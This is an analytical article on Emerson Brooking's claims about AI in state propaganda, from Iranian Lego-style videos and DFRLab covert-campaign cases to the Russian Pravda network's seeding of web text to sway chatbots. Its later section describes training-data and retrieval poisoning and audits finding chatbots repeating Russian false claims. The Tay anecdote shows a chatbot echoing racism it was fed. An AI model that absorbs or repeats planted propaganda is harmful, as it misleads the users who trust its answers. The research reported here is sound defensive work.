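# Emerson T. Brooking on generative AI in state influence operations

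## Who Brooking is and what he claims about AI and propaganda

Emerson T. Brooking is a writer and policy analyst who studies how governments, armies and militant groups fight over public opinion online. In *LikeWar* (2018), P. W. Singer and Brooking argued that social media had led states and armed groups to compete for public attention much as they compete for territory. In 2019 Brooking joined the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group inside the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In early 2026, as the lab's director of strategy, he gave several short accounts of how artificial intelligence was changing state propaganda.

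An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape what a foreign or domestic public believes, discusses or does. Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Large language models (LLMs), the basis of chatbots, learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Few analysts doubt that these tools have made propaganda cheaper to produce, but it is much less clear whether they have made it more persuasive.

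### Career

Brooking studied political science and classics at the University of Pennsylvania. He then worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, first on defence budgets and strategy and later as a research fellow. He also advised the National Security Council, the Joint Staff and US intelligence agencies on information warfare, according to the Atlantic Council (2019) press release announcing his move to DFRLab. His job there was to apply the lab's research to policy.

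The Atlantic Council started DFRLab in 2016. Its staff set out to analyse disinformation about the Russian invasion of eastern Ukraine and, by the lab's own account, to prove the Russian presence there by open-source methods. Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can obtain, such as social media posts, photographs and satellite images. They might work out where a soldier took a selfie by matching a building behind him to the same building in a satellite image. DFRLab also sets research standards and trains others in these techniques. The Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab* reports more than 1,000 investigations so far. Brooking oversaw the lab's work on foreign manipulation and published some of it under his own name, including a March 2025 investigation with Victoria Olari into a campaign that used a Telegram channel and thousands of Facebook accounts to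 oppose Moldova's pro-European course. He often cites colleagues' work, so the lab's findings still need to be distinguished from his own opinions.

From 2022 to 2023 he took leave to serve as a cyber policy adviser at the Pentagon, where he was an author of the 2023 Defense Department Cyber Strategy. The department sent the strategy to Congress in May 2023 and published an unclassified summary on 12 September (Lawfare, *Defense Dept. Releases 2023 Cyber Strategy Summary*, 2023). The full document remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell which parts are his.

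Brooking seems to have left DFRLab during 2026. In the spring, his staff profile, *Emerson T. Brooking*, listed him as director of strategy and resident senior fellow. By October, DFRLab listed him as a former resident senior fellow but gave no departure date.

### *LikeWar* and the contest for attention

Singer and Brooking open the book with Donald Trump's first tweet, in May 2009, and then describe the Islamic State's advance on the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014. The militants publicised the attack under the hashtag #AllEyesOnISIS, with selfies, convoy pictures and videos of executions. Mosul's garrison officially had 25,000 soldiers but actually had about 10,000, many of whom followed the advance on their phones. Thousands fled before the some 1,500 attackers reached the city.

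From cases like this Singer and Brooking concluded that power in online conflict lies in "the command of attention". They argued that an invented event can have real consequences if people believe in it, and that a true event may have none if it goes unnoticed. They named narrative, emotion, authenticity, community and inundation (sheer volume) as the most effective tools. They also thought social media had ended a long record of failure in propaganda aimed at enemy populations. During the Blitz the British had listened to Nazi Germany's English-language radio to laugh at it, and the North Vietnamese had used American propaganda leaflets, dropped in the tens of millions, as toilet paper. With social media, they argued, anyone with a smartphone could address the enemy's public directly.

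The Mosul story supports only part of this. The campaign plainly reached the defenders, but Singer and Brooking also report that the Iraqi army in the region lacked training, often went unpaid and barely trusted the police. An army in that state might have fled without the online campaign. The leaflets deserve as much notice as the smartphones, since tens of millions of them achieved nothing.

Late in *LikeWar*, Singer and Brooking discuss machine-generated speech. They use the term MADCOM, for "machine-driven communications tool", and quote Matt Chessen, a State Department technology adviser who had set out the idea a year earlier. *The MADCOM future* (Chessen, 2017) warned that AI would give propagandists much greater power to manipulate people by drawing on the data trails that everyone leaves. Singer and Brooking describe a MADCOM as a chatbot that has no script and has learned patterns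 of speech from millions of conversations. They expected that people would soon be unable to tell such accounts from human ones. Someone who ran a network of them could push a topic up the rankings by having the fake accounts talk to each other. Given a voter database, the same system could write a personalized narrative for every resident of a country. They also reported that software could already imitate a voice fairly well from a minute of audio, and they predicted that users would eventually be able to create a convincing likeness of any scene or person.

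Singer and Brooking predicted well what the technology would do. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, fake drone footage, fabricated satellite images and synthetic statements often reached millions of viewers, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). Their political forecast, which had humanity "teetering at the edge of a cliff", was too dark, at least for several years. AI-made content did not derail the 2024 elections, and before the Iran war it was only a small portion of the misleading material in circulation, as *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes. That paper is from the Brookings Institution, a think tank whose name resembles Brooking's by coincidence.

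They also expected machine-generated propaganda to work mainly by being mistaken for real. They did not anticipate that a government's supporters might win a large audience with obviously animated videos, as Iran's supporters did in 2026 with Lego-style cartoons.

Singer and Brooking retell the story of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from whoever spoke to it. Trolls fed it racism and Holocaust denial, it repeated both, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Singer and Brooking concluded that neural networks, the pattern-learning systems behind such chatbots, are only as good as their inputs. Brooking returned to that weakness in 2026.

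### Scale, reach and effect

The word "impact" tends to conflate a campaign's scale, reach and effect. Scale is how much the campaign produces, reach is how many people see it, and effect is what changes because they saw it. Suppose an office of propagandists writes 100 posts a day and 2,000 people read them. The office then buys access to a language model and publishes 1,000 posts a day, but the same 2,000 people read them and nobody changes their mind. The campaign's scale has risen tenfold, but its reach is the same and it has had no effect.

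In April 2026, DFRLab researchers found that a China-linked network targeting Tibetan exile elections had grown more sophisticated but had limited reach. The investigation is listed in DFRLab's *Examining the Future of AI*.

### What experts expected in 2023

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a long assessment of what language models might do for propagandists. It drew on a workshop they had held with 30 specialists in October 2021. The paper is now useful as a historical record of what well-informed people expected before most of the evidence existed. It covers only text and only operations that are covert or deceptive. This definition is narrower than the one above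 and would exclude a video that a government posts openly under its own name.

They began by reasoning that if a model can write propaganda for less money than a human, more groups will find it worth trying, and firms that sell propaganda as a service may gain an advantage. Existing campaigns can grow without hiring. Expensive tactics, such as testing messages across several platforms, become affordable, and new ones become possible, such as a chatbot that argues with one person at a time.

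Goldstein and colleagues also listed more credible and persuasive messages among the likely changes. Propagandists often give themselves away through a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error, and a model could supply the fluency and local knowledge they lack. Detection would also get harder, because investigators frequently discover a campaign when its accounts paste the same text over and over, and a model can word every post differently.

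The expectation in 2023 was that campaigns would become cheaper, larger and more persuasive. The authors had high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but they called many of the specific developments "possibilities rather than inevitabilities". They also listed what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the output, and an audience that the output affects. A better model helps greatly with scale, but it does not by itself provide the distribution needed to reach people or a receptive audience, without which a campaign has no effect.

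Effect is also the hardest of these to measure. Researchers usually count clicks and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues considered inadequate as measures of influence. Sometimes an operation clearly caused an event, as in 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, organised both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Neither would have happened without it. More often the effect is unclear. Goldstein and colleagues cite work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who compared Twitter users who had interacted with the agency's accounts with users who had not, and found no substantial difference in their political attitudes. An operation may also succeed without changing anyone's opinion, if it distracts people from an awkward story or leaves them unsure whether to believe anything they see.

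In their study's footnotes, Goldstein and colleagues cite *Americans Were Worried About the Wrong Threat*, an *Atlantic* essay by Brooking and Jacob Shapiro, for the view that domestic influence operations are more worrying than foreign ones.

### Three claims to test

Brooking makes three claims about AI and propaganda in a short article and a handful of press interviews published between January and spring 2026.

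In an interview for Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026), Brooking called AI propaganda "inevitable". "Slopaganda" is cheap, easily shared AI-made content, often obviously artificial, that serves as propaganda. In his view, it works by winning attention, which he called the most valuable currency. Novelty captures attention, and instantly recognisable imagery can draw in people with no interest in politics who would otherwise have ignored the war.

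This is the argument of *LikeWar* applied to new tools. Brooking's claim of inevitability is bolder than anything Goldstein and colleagues were willing to say, but it is hard to test now that the event has happened. His claim about attention can be tested, but it only concerns reach, and people may watch a video to the end without changing their minds. The claim also doesn't depend much on AI. Brooking said that familiar imagery holds attention whether or not AI made it, and one of his examples was the White House's clips of air strikes spliced with video games, which according to Axios appeared to involve no AI.

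Brooking told the Reuters Institute that information conflict depends on recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of a platform sees next. "You would not have this kind of information conflict without them," he said. According to Brooking, no social media platform now lets people discover content only through the accounts they follow or the interests they state.

That claim would be too strong if it covered all influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues cite reporting on Iranian agents who slipped into small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels to spread divisive material, and messages in a small chat group reach its members without a recommendation system. But Brooking uses the words "this kind" to limit his claim to the mass contest of memes and short videos, where it is much more plausible. Confirming it would require comparing how far the same material spreads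 with and without recommendations.

**Brooking argues that the newer danger is propaganda written for AI models, which the public cannot see.** He made this case in January 2026 in his signed entry in *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, a collection of forecasts by Atlantic Council staff (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026). He called the practice AI poisoning, which means placing material where models will learn or retrieve it to change their answers. His main example was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that has published millions of articles, most of which, he wrote, no human ever reads.

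Brooking predicted that the problem would reach the mainstream during 2026. He estimated that training data, the text a model learns from before release, runs roughly two years behind events, so material planted earlier was only now about to surface. He added that nobody can reliably audit what a deployed model contains. Specialists had spent a decade learning to expose disinformation "where people can see it", he said, but people could not see this kind. Tay had been the easy case because it was corrupted in public and within hours.

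This last claim does not follow from the other two and partly conflicts with them. An article that no human will read does not have to be novel or promoted by a recommendation algorithm, as long as a web crawler can find it. Evidence about viral videos therefore cannot support or refute the claim. The claim depends on whether planted text gets into models, whether it changes their answers, and whether the people who ask then believe something false.

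### His wider view of AI

Brooking also talked about AI in general for the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the latest edition of an annual series on how the coming decade might unfold. He said a policymaker who asked a language model what would happen next would be "very poorly served".

He was also sceptical about progress. He said capability had grown exponentially because companies had used exponentially more processing power and energy, which could not go on for ever, and "soon there will be something that feels like a ceiling". He suggested watching context windows and investment. He thought the context window, the amount of material a model can process at once, would have to grow enormously before anyone could speak of artificial general intelligence. If investors stopped financing AI companies at ever-higher valuations, he said, the shock would spread through the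 whole field. He also worried that the most capable systems might become so expensive that only a few people could use them.

By December 2026, AI had not reached the ceiling Brooking predicted. AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. His premise about inputs was more accurate than his conclusion. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, but capability kept rising. The error does little to weaken his claims about propaganda, which require only models that can produce fluent posts and eye-catching video, and such models already exist.

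Brooking feared that AI might never become good at predicting the future and yet seem good enough that people would leave the task to it. They might then rely on it to decide how to live, forgetting that people had built it from limited data at a particular moment. They would consider only the futures that it presented as possible. Brooking told the Atlantic Council that he would see this as a tragedy however capable AI became. Propagandists would also gain more from AI poisoning, since altering a model's output has more effect when more people defer to it.

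## What investigators saw in AI propaganda made for people

Brooking's fullest commentary on AI propaganda concerns the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In interviews with Axios and the Reuters Institute, he attributed the large audiences for some of the war's propaganda to novelty, familiar imagery and recommendation algorithms, which bring viewers in, and to stories that keep them watching.

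Brooking considered Iran's Lego-style videos the real innovation of the war. Many of them mock Donald Trump in rap. The videos are several minutes long, and he thought people kept watching because the format was new and the story makes sense only to those who watch all of it. He told Axios that the makers first chose Lego as an easy way to get a point across, then kept it as their style.

The White House's supercuts, rapid montages of air strikes, drew on films such as *Top Gun* and video games such as *Call of Duty*. "There is no story in that content," Brooking told the Reuters Institute. He read the clips as a threat of more strikes against anyone who disobeyed.

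He thought both styles belonged to a new generation of war propaganda that began to take shape after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. He worried that such content trivialised a conflict that had killed thousands. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch similarly feared that treating war as a game would lead to more conflict and more harm to civilians.

The White House clips do not fit easily with Brooking's argument about stories. One of them, which spliced missile strikes on Iran with *Call of Duty*, drew millions of views, according to NDTV's *From Missiles To Memes*, so a clip can evidently reach a large audience without a story. The two governments may have wanted different audiences, though. Darren Linvill, who co-directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University, said in RTÉ's *Slopaganda* that the White House was addressing Trump's own base, while Iran was fighting "a global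 war" for opinion. Supporters may need no story to enjoy a display of force. Brooking's point was also about how long people watch, which view counts don't measure. Figures for how many viewers finished each video would test it.

### Who made the Lego videos, and who saw them

A Tehran company called Explosive Media made the best-known Lego-style videos. It reportedly has fewer than ten employees and had released about ten of the videos when Small Wars Journal described it. The company existed before the war, but its earlier work was reportedly rather primitive. At least one other video came from the Revayat Fath Institute, which NDTV describes as linked to the Iranian state.

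Explosive Media calls itself independent. Its spokesman, who goes by "Mr Explosive", at first denied to the BBC that he worked for the Iranian government, but admitted under further questioning that the government was a "customer". Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) summarises an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN at the end of November 2026, in which he again claimed independence. He said that the group earned money by selling and licensing its music, and that a member of the US military gave it part of his monthly salary. The second claim would suit the group's message whether or not it is true. Gooya News adds that Canada's foreign ministry thinks the group is probably linked to Saeed Jalili, who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

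It is unclear from the word "customer" which videos the government paid for, or whether it chose their content. But the group released English-language videos for foreign platforms while the authorities had shut down the internet for most Iranians. It could hardly have done so without official tolerance.

The best figure for the Lego videos themselves comes from RRM Canada (2026), the same ministry's unit for monitoring foreign interference. It estimated that at least 83 million users worldwide viewed them in March 2026, more on TikTok than on any other platform. Coverage by the BBC, CNN and the *New York Times* added to the audience.

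A larger figure, about 900 million views, measures activity on roughly 150 X accounts belonging to Iranian embassies and officials. It comes from *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war* by Sikora and Bodnar (2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based group that studies extremism and disinformation. They compared the first 50 days of the war with the 50 days before it. Posts rose almost fourfold, from about 10,500 to 40,000, and total views rose from 55 million to 896 million. Average views per post grew slightly more than fourfold, from roughly 5,200 to 22,400. During the war, 200 posts passed a million views, compared with two before it, so half of one per cent of the posts drew at least a fifth of the views.

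Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain the rise, and they credit the embassies' new style of jokes, memes and AI videos. They may be right, but the style changed just as the war began, and their figures cannot separate the two. Embassies that had kept to formal statements would have made a useful comparison. Sikora and Bodnar also conclude that Iran improved its image abroad, but they measured only engagement, not opinion. Their totals are also puzzling because they show more than three times as many shares as likes, even though the most-liked post had 216,000 likes and the most-shared had only 46,000 shares.

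ISD also found some support for what Brooking said about algorithms. Its *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks of about 20 X accounts each, which drew more than a billion views in the war's first month. Neither had a huge following. The larger had slightly under a million followers in total but averaged 27.6 million views a day. ISD attributed this to X's algorithmic "For You" feed and to reposts by prominent accounts. However, ISD's analysts had found the first accounts in each network through that same feed, so they were bound to find accounts that the algorithm was already promoting. They found no proof that a state ran either network, and the operators may simply have wanted money.

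### What AI added to the Iranian campaign

The embassies' jokes suggest that little of Brooking's explanation depends on AI, as do the White House supercuts, which were apparently made without it. The embassies' most-viewed post, with 24.1 million views, was an AI video in which Jesus slaps Trump into a pit of fire. But the embassy in Zimbabwe drew 6.9 million views with plain text, replying "We've lost the keys" when Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz. Another hit, an AI video of Trump singing about a blockade, was made by a German content creator and merely posted by the embassy in South Africa.

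AI's clearest contribution was speed. Linvill told RTÉ that content of this sort would have taken "a minimum of weeks" to produce a few years earlier, whereas Iran's supporters could now respond to events as they happened. Speed matters for attention because a cartoon about a threat is topical the next day but not a month later. AI also let a company of fewer than ten people produce animated films with songs. Before AI, a government commissioning such films would have needed a larger studio and more time.

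Emma Briant, a specialist in information warfare at the University of Notre Dame, suggested to RTÉ that a country like Iran once lacked the expertise to address Western audiences, but that models trained on Western data now provide the humour and cultural references. Goldstein and colleagues had expected AI to help with local knowledge in this way. The embassies' quick, funny replies in English make it less certain that Iran needed this help, unless a chatbot wrote them too.

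Brooking's reasoning also implies that the advantage may not last. If novelty attracts attention and AI lets anyone copy a novel format within days, each format should lose its appeal sooner. A propagandist would then need a steady supply of new ideas, which would be harder to get than the model.

### Campaigns with little or no audience

Most of the covert campaigns that DFRLab investigated had far smaller audiences than the Lego videos. The Moldovan campaign that Brooking and Olari investigated appears not to have used generative AI, which they do not mention in DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025). They traced 4,484 accounts that posted 15,284 comments between October 2024 and March 2025, attacking President Maia Sandu and promoting Ilan Shor, a convicted pro-Kremlin politician. Every comment linked to one Telegram channel.

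The operators used crude methods, reusing twelve message templates across platforms and pasting one appeal to "stop Maia Sandu" word for word 95 times. Some accounts posing as Moldovans had implausible names, such as Toni Ozminkowski. Most of the 4,338 Facebook accounts posted a single comment and had disappeared by mid-March 2025, while 146 Telegram accounts produced 60 per cent of all the comments. The operators reached 15,000 comments without a language model, which could have reworded each comment and made the network harder to spot, as Goldstein and colleagues had warned. Olari and Brooking measured this output carefully but did not count how many people read the comments or followed the link.

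A year later, at least 25 TikTok accounts spread AI-made videos against Sandu and her party and urged people to protest on 25 March, according to DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026). The protests did not take place.

The simplest use of AI is to make a profile picture for a fake account. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (May 2025), by Ali Chenrose (a pen name) and Max Rizzuto, explains how the technique changed. Early fakes came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones until it no longer can. The popular GAN face generator produced random portraits, often with mismatched earrings or a distorted collar. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by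 a written description, so the user can choose the person's clothes, age and surroundings.

Chenrose and Rizzuto trace the newer pictures through several campaigns:

- A network on X promoted the Emirati president of the COP28 climate summit in late 2023. Some of its accounts had near-identical portraits of women in front of landmarks.
- More than 100 accounts probably tied to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, used lifelike portraits. The Israeli government had paid the firm for a campaign aimed at Americans and Canadians.
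- Fake accounts behind a pro-Russian advertising campaign in Moldova had portraits that still carried the watermark of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image model.

These pictures saved the operators work but gave investigators new clues. DFRLab found versions of the same invented man on several STOIC accounts. Midjourney, a popular image generator, produces four variants at a time, so an investigator who finds three can reasonably look for a fourth. Chenrose and Rizzuto thought it was "not yet clear" how audiences respond to AI-made images, and few of the cases they knew had reached a wide public.

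The China-linked cases of 2026 show that better pictures do little for a campaign that has no audience. Both involve Spamouflage, a pro-China network that Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) identified 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram profiles that used AI-generated images to attack the exile government and its leader, Penpa Tsering. Fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times, but no real user responded to it. Only one post in a Tibetan group seems to have started a genuine discussion.

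Some of the same profiles had attacked Tsering in July 2022 with visibly worse images, probably because the operators did not yet have AI image tools. This is close to a before-and-after comparison with the same actor and target. But DFRLab gives no engagement figures for 2022, so the comparison shows only that the images improved and that almost nobody responded to the improved ones. The researchers suggest that the response was low because the operators posted from ordinary profiles with limited reach and had no established pages.

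In the Philippines, Spamouflage tried to reach the existing audience of left-wing activists' Facebook pages. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026) covers 50 profiles that filled the pages' comment sections with attacks on President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. Many posts on those pages concerned two students whom the army had killed in a clash with communist rebels, but the Spamouflage accounts mostly wrote about corruption and national leaders instead. The network also ran two Facebook groups of its own, where fake members posted and liked protest videos. DFRLab describes the engagement in only one of these groups, and no real community formed there.

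A separate Philippine network used AI images on the same pages to accuse the activists of serving the insurgency. DFRLab judged with moderate confidence that an army civil-military operations battalion, or people connected to it, may have supported this second network. It found no proof that the armed forces as an institution had ordered the network's activity, and could not rule out a private contractor. The network's pages had few followers and little organic engagement.

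AI-made material can find viewers without a government's fame behind it. In March 2026, DFRLab reported on a group of YouTube channels that had drawn nearly two billion views with synthetic news anchors and machine-written scripts about the war in Ukraine. The operators were farming views from an audience that already wanted news of the war, whereas Spamouflage was offering Tibetans and Filipinos material that few of them wanted to see.

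### The 2024 American election

Brooking oversaw DFRLab's largest collection of cases, the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker for the 2024 US election. By January 2025 it held more than 75 entries, each an allegation rather than a proven operation. The researchers scored each allegation in two ways (DFRLab, 2024). They used a six-step "breakout scale" to rate how far the material had spread, from a single community on one platform up to a policy response or a call for violence. They also used 18 true-or-false statements to rate the quality of the accusation, including whether the accuser had a financial interest or published the data. Neither score takes into account whether the operation used AI, so the scores alone can't be used to determine whether AI-assisted campaigns spread further than others.

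Some of the cases did involve AI. DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* (2024) lists an Iranian operation, Storm-2035, that used language models to fill fake news sites with plagiarised and false articles aimed at both Democrats and Republicans. OpenAI reported that Spamouflage and Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates real news sites, had used its tools. Millions of people saw a video in which a man falsely accused the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, of abuse. Fact-checkers identified the video as AI-generated, and US intelligence officials attributed it to Russia.

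Brooking said little about AI when he commented on the 2024 US election, and he did not single it out as a cause of either the scale or the effects of foreign interference. In the Atlantic Council's *What to know about foreign meddling in the US election* (2024), he said that this interference had surpassed both 2016 and 2020 "by sheer volume", but that its consequences should be weighed against the "far more viral, sophisticated, and dangerous" falsehoods that Americans spread among themselves. A colleague at the lab thought the foreign campaigns had not significantly changed Americans' opinions or behaviour.

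DFRLab's *a look back at 2024* (2025) concluded that people had "overstated" AI's part in undermining elections. The lab's researchers had seen cases in Europe, South Africa and Brazil, but none had the consequences that observers feared. Jackson and Conroy had reached a similar view for the lab before the vote in *Apocalypse later?* (2024), after nine interviews, a survey and an expert forum. They expected AI to make old threats more common and let more people carry them out. One respondent doubted that AI would add much even there, since a hundred wage workers in an office in Russia or China could write the messages. Others pointed out that voters already ignored most political texts and automated calls, and that more messages would not make them pay attention.

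### Russia and China

Russian and Chinese operators use much the same AI tools but differ more clearly in how they look for an audience. Brooking noted that in 2024 Russia spent ten million dollars trying to infiltrate far-right American media, while Doppelganger spread tens of thousands of false stories and staged videos. An American intelligence official said that year that Russia was using AI to speed up and improve such work. Kenton Thibaut, who studies China at DFRLab, told the Atlantic Council that China-linked operations had used generative AI and fake American personas on more than 50 platforms. These operations concentrated on congressional and local races, where they opposed politicians critical of China.

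The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. Gateway Journalism Review's *War propaganda in the Age of AI* describes AI-generated Ukrainian soldiers who complained on TikTok that their front line was collapsing. It also describes fake news reports of a hantavirus outbreak in France, which showed signs of a Russian campaign. Clemson researchers linked a Moscow firm to the hijacking of real people's accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Unlike the profiles that Spamouflage apparently buys from a Telegram vendor, hijacked accounts come with followers.

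Russia's fakes depend on viewers believing them. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, called Iran's cartoons trolling, in which "deception isn't the point". Chinese operators have tried deception too. In 2024 Spamouflage posted a deepfake of Marcos taking drugs, to amplify a rumour that had started within the Philippines. These examples are weak evidence that Russia is better at this, because journalists pick out Russian fakes that millions of people saw, while DFRLab's researchers described whole Chinese networks, including the posts that nobody read.

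### Cases that nobody caught

The same problem affects any attempt to generalise from case studies, because investigators can describe only the campaigns they catch. They often catch careless operators, who leave a watermark in a portrait, paste the same sentence 95 times or, in a Russian operation that Jackson and Conroy mention, forget to delete a chatbot prompt from a web page. They might never find a competent operator who used AI to avoid such mistakes. Investigators also describe famous campaigns, such as the Lego videos, because so many people have seen them. The case studies therefore include many clumsy failures and a few spectacular successes, and it is hard to know what the campaigns between those extremes look like.

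The cases also lack a comparison group. The Moldovan protests of March 2026 did not happen, but the outcome might have been the same without the AI videos. To learn what AI adds, a researcher would need to compare similar campaigns with and without it, or similar audiences that did and did not see the material.

Even basic counts have become harder to obtain. For the 2020 election, DFRLab measured how widely each allegation circulated on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. It dropped the measure in 2024 because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking posts, and other platforms had restricted access to their data. By June 2026, Meta had also hidden information about who shares a post, which investigators had used to trace a campaign from one page to the next.

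## Propaganda written for AI models, and the audit of training data

Brooking's January 2026 forecast concerns text whose publishers may not care whether anyone reads it, unlike fake accounts or cartoons, which investigators can trace because their makers wanted people to see them. In his collection with colleagues, he wrote that the Pravda network's articles, aimed at more than 80 countries, "seem intended" for web crawlers, the programs that gather pages for AI training data.

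He then wrote that "the strategy is working". Pravda articles had appeared in Wikipedia, in X's Community Notes and in chatbots' answers, and other researchers had shown that trace amounts of bad data could poison a large model. He predicted a "staggering research and policy challenge" in 2026, based on this evidence, his estimate of a two-year lag in training data, and his doubts about audits.

### The Pravda network

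The Pravda network is named after the Russian word for truth. Viginum, a French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. Its sites copy and machine-translate nearly all their material from Russian state media, Telegram channels and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024. Joseph Bodnar of ISD put the total at seven million by March 2026 in *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the transcript of an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank.

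The evidence that Pravda's operators are aiming at AI models is indirect. The sites attract few human readers but make their pages easy for crawlers to find. Researchers also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow and who told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs a different group of sites, called CopyCop, and Bodnar knew of no CopyCop site that had appeared in a chatbot's answers. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that it motivated Pravda's operators. Brooking's "seem intended" fits this evidence better than the "almost certainly" that his lab used three months later.

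### Two routes into an answer

A planted article can affect a chatbot's answer through the retrieval layer, the web search that many chatbots run while answering. It can also affect the answer through training, in which a developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts its training text well. A model that learns from an article in training keeps no record of where the information came from.

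A company can quickly fix what a chatbot retrieves by blocking a site, ranking it lower or labelling it. Bodnar pointed out that researchers have catalogued the Pravda sites and that AI companies know which ones they are. But the companies don't apply these measures consistently. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users material from EU-sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Fixing a trained model is much harder, because a developer cannot simply delete one article from the weights.

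### What chatbots retrieved

Brooking's evidence that the strategy was working came largely from DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a March 2025 study by Amaury Lesplingart of the Finnish company CheckFirst and Valentin Châtelet of DFRLab. They counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were on Russian and Ukrainian pages, and only 133 were in English. The most-linked site was crimea-news, the network's earliest, which probably predates any plan to influence chatbots.

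They also found 153 Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, that cited the Pravda network. Most of these notes cited its pages to debunk false claims or expose their Russian origin, but Brooking counted the citations as a sign of Russian success.

Lesplingart and Châtelet asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about Pravda material in what they called "a simple test", and none warned that it came from an influence operation. They gave no count of questions or answers, so the test shows that chatbots could repeat Pravda material but not how often they did.

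The same month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten chatbots it tested repeated the network's claims about a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

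Differences in prompt wording probably explain part of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. The Daily Declaration (2025) says NewsGuard's prompts drew on 15 false stories and gives "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as an example. That question assumes the ban happened, and six of the ten chatbots accepted that premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social and requested a yes or no. In an earlier audit of another Russian network, NewsGuard had also used prompts that no ordinary user would type, written as if by a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation.

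The two teams also chose questions and counted answers differently. Three of the 13 questions in the Manchester and Bern test were about famous claims that the mainstream press had thoroughly debunked, and none of these produced a Pravda link. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much each difference matters.

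In the 416 answers, a Pravda link was also a poor proxy for a false answer. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site. Its errors may have come from other pages or from its training, or they may have been hallucinated. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 links, mostly in answers that did not support the false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", topics that reputable sources have covered so little that a search turns up whatever exists. Every link came in reply to a narrow question, often about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine or Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Russia had succeeded in grooming the models, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

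I'd expect a flood of articles to work unevenly, however.

A network that publishes on everything, in dozens of languages, will fill data voids whether or not it aims at them, and its pages will do best on topics that no one else covers. Data voids and deliberate flooding are therefore compatible explanations. Alyukov and colleagues have a stronger argument that ordinary users are unlikely to encounter this material, because they would have to ask a very specific question about an obscure topic and then get past the chatbot's safeguards.

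Tests in 2026 produced an even wider range of results, again depending on the questions:

- The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers each.
- The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). About one in six supported claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, while 52 per cent rebutted them.
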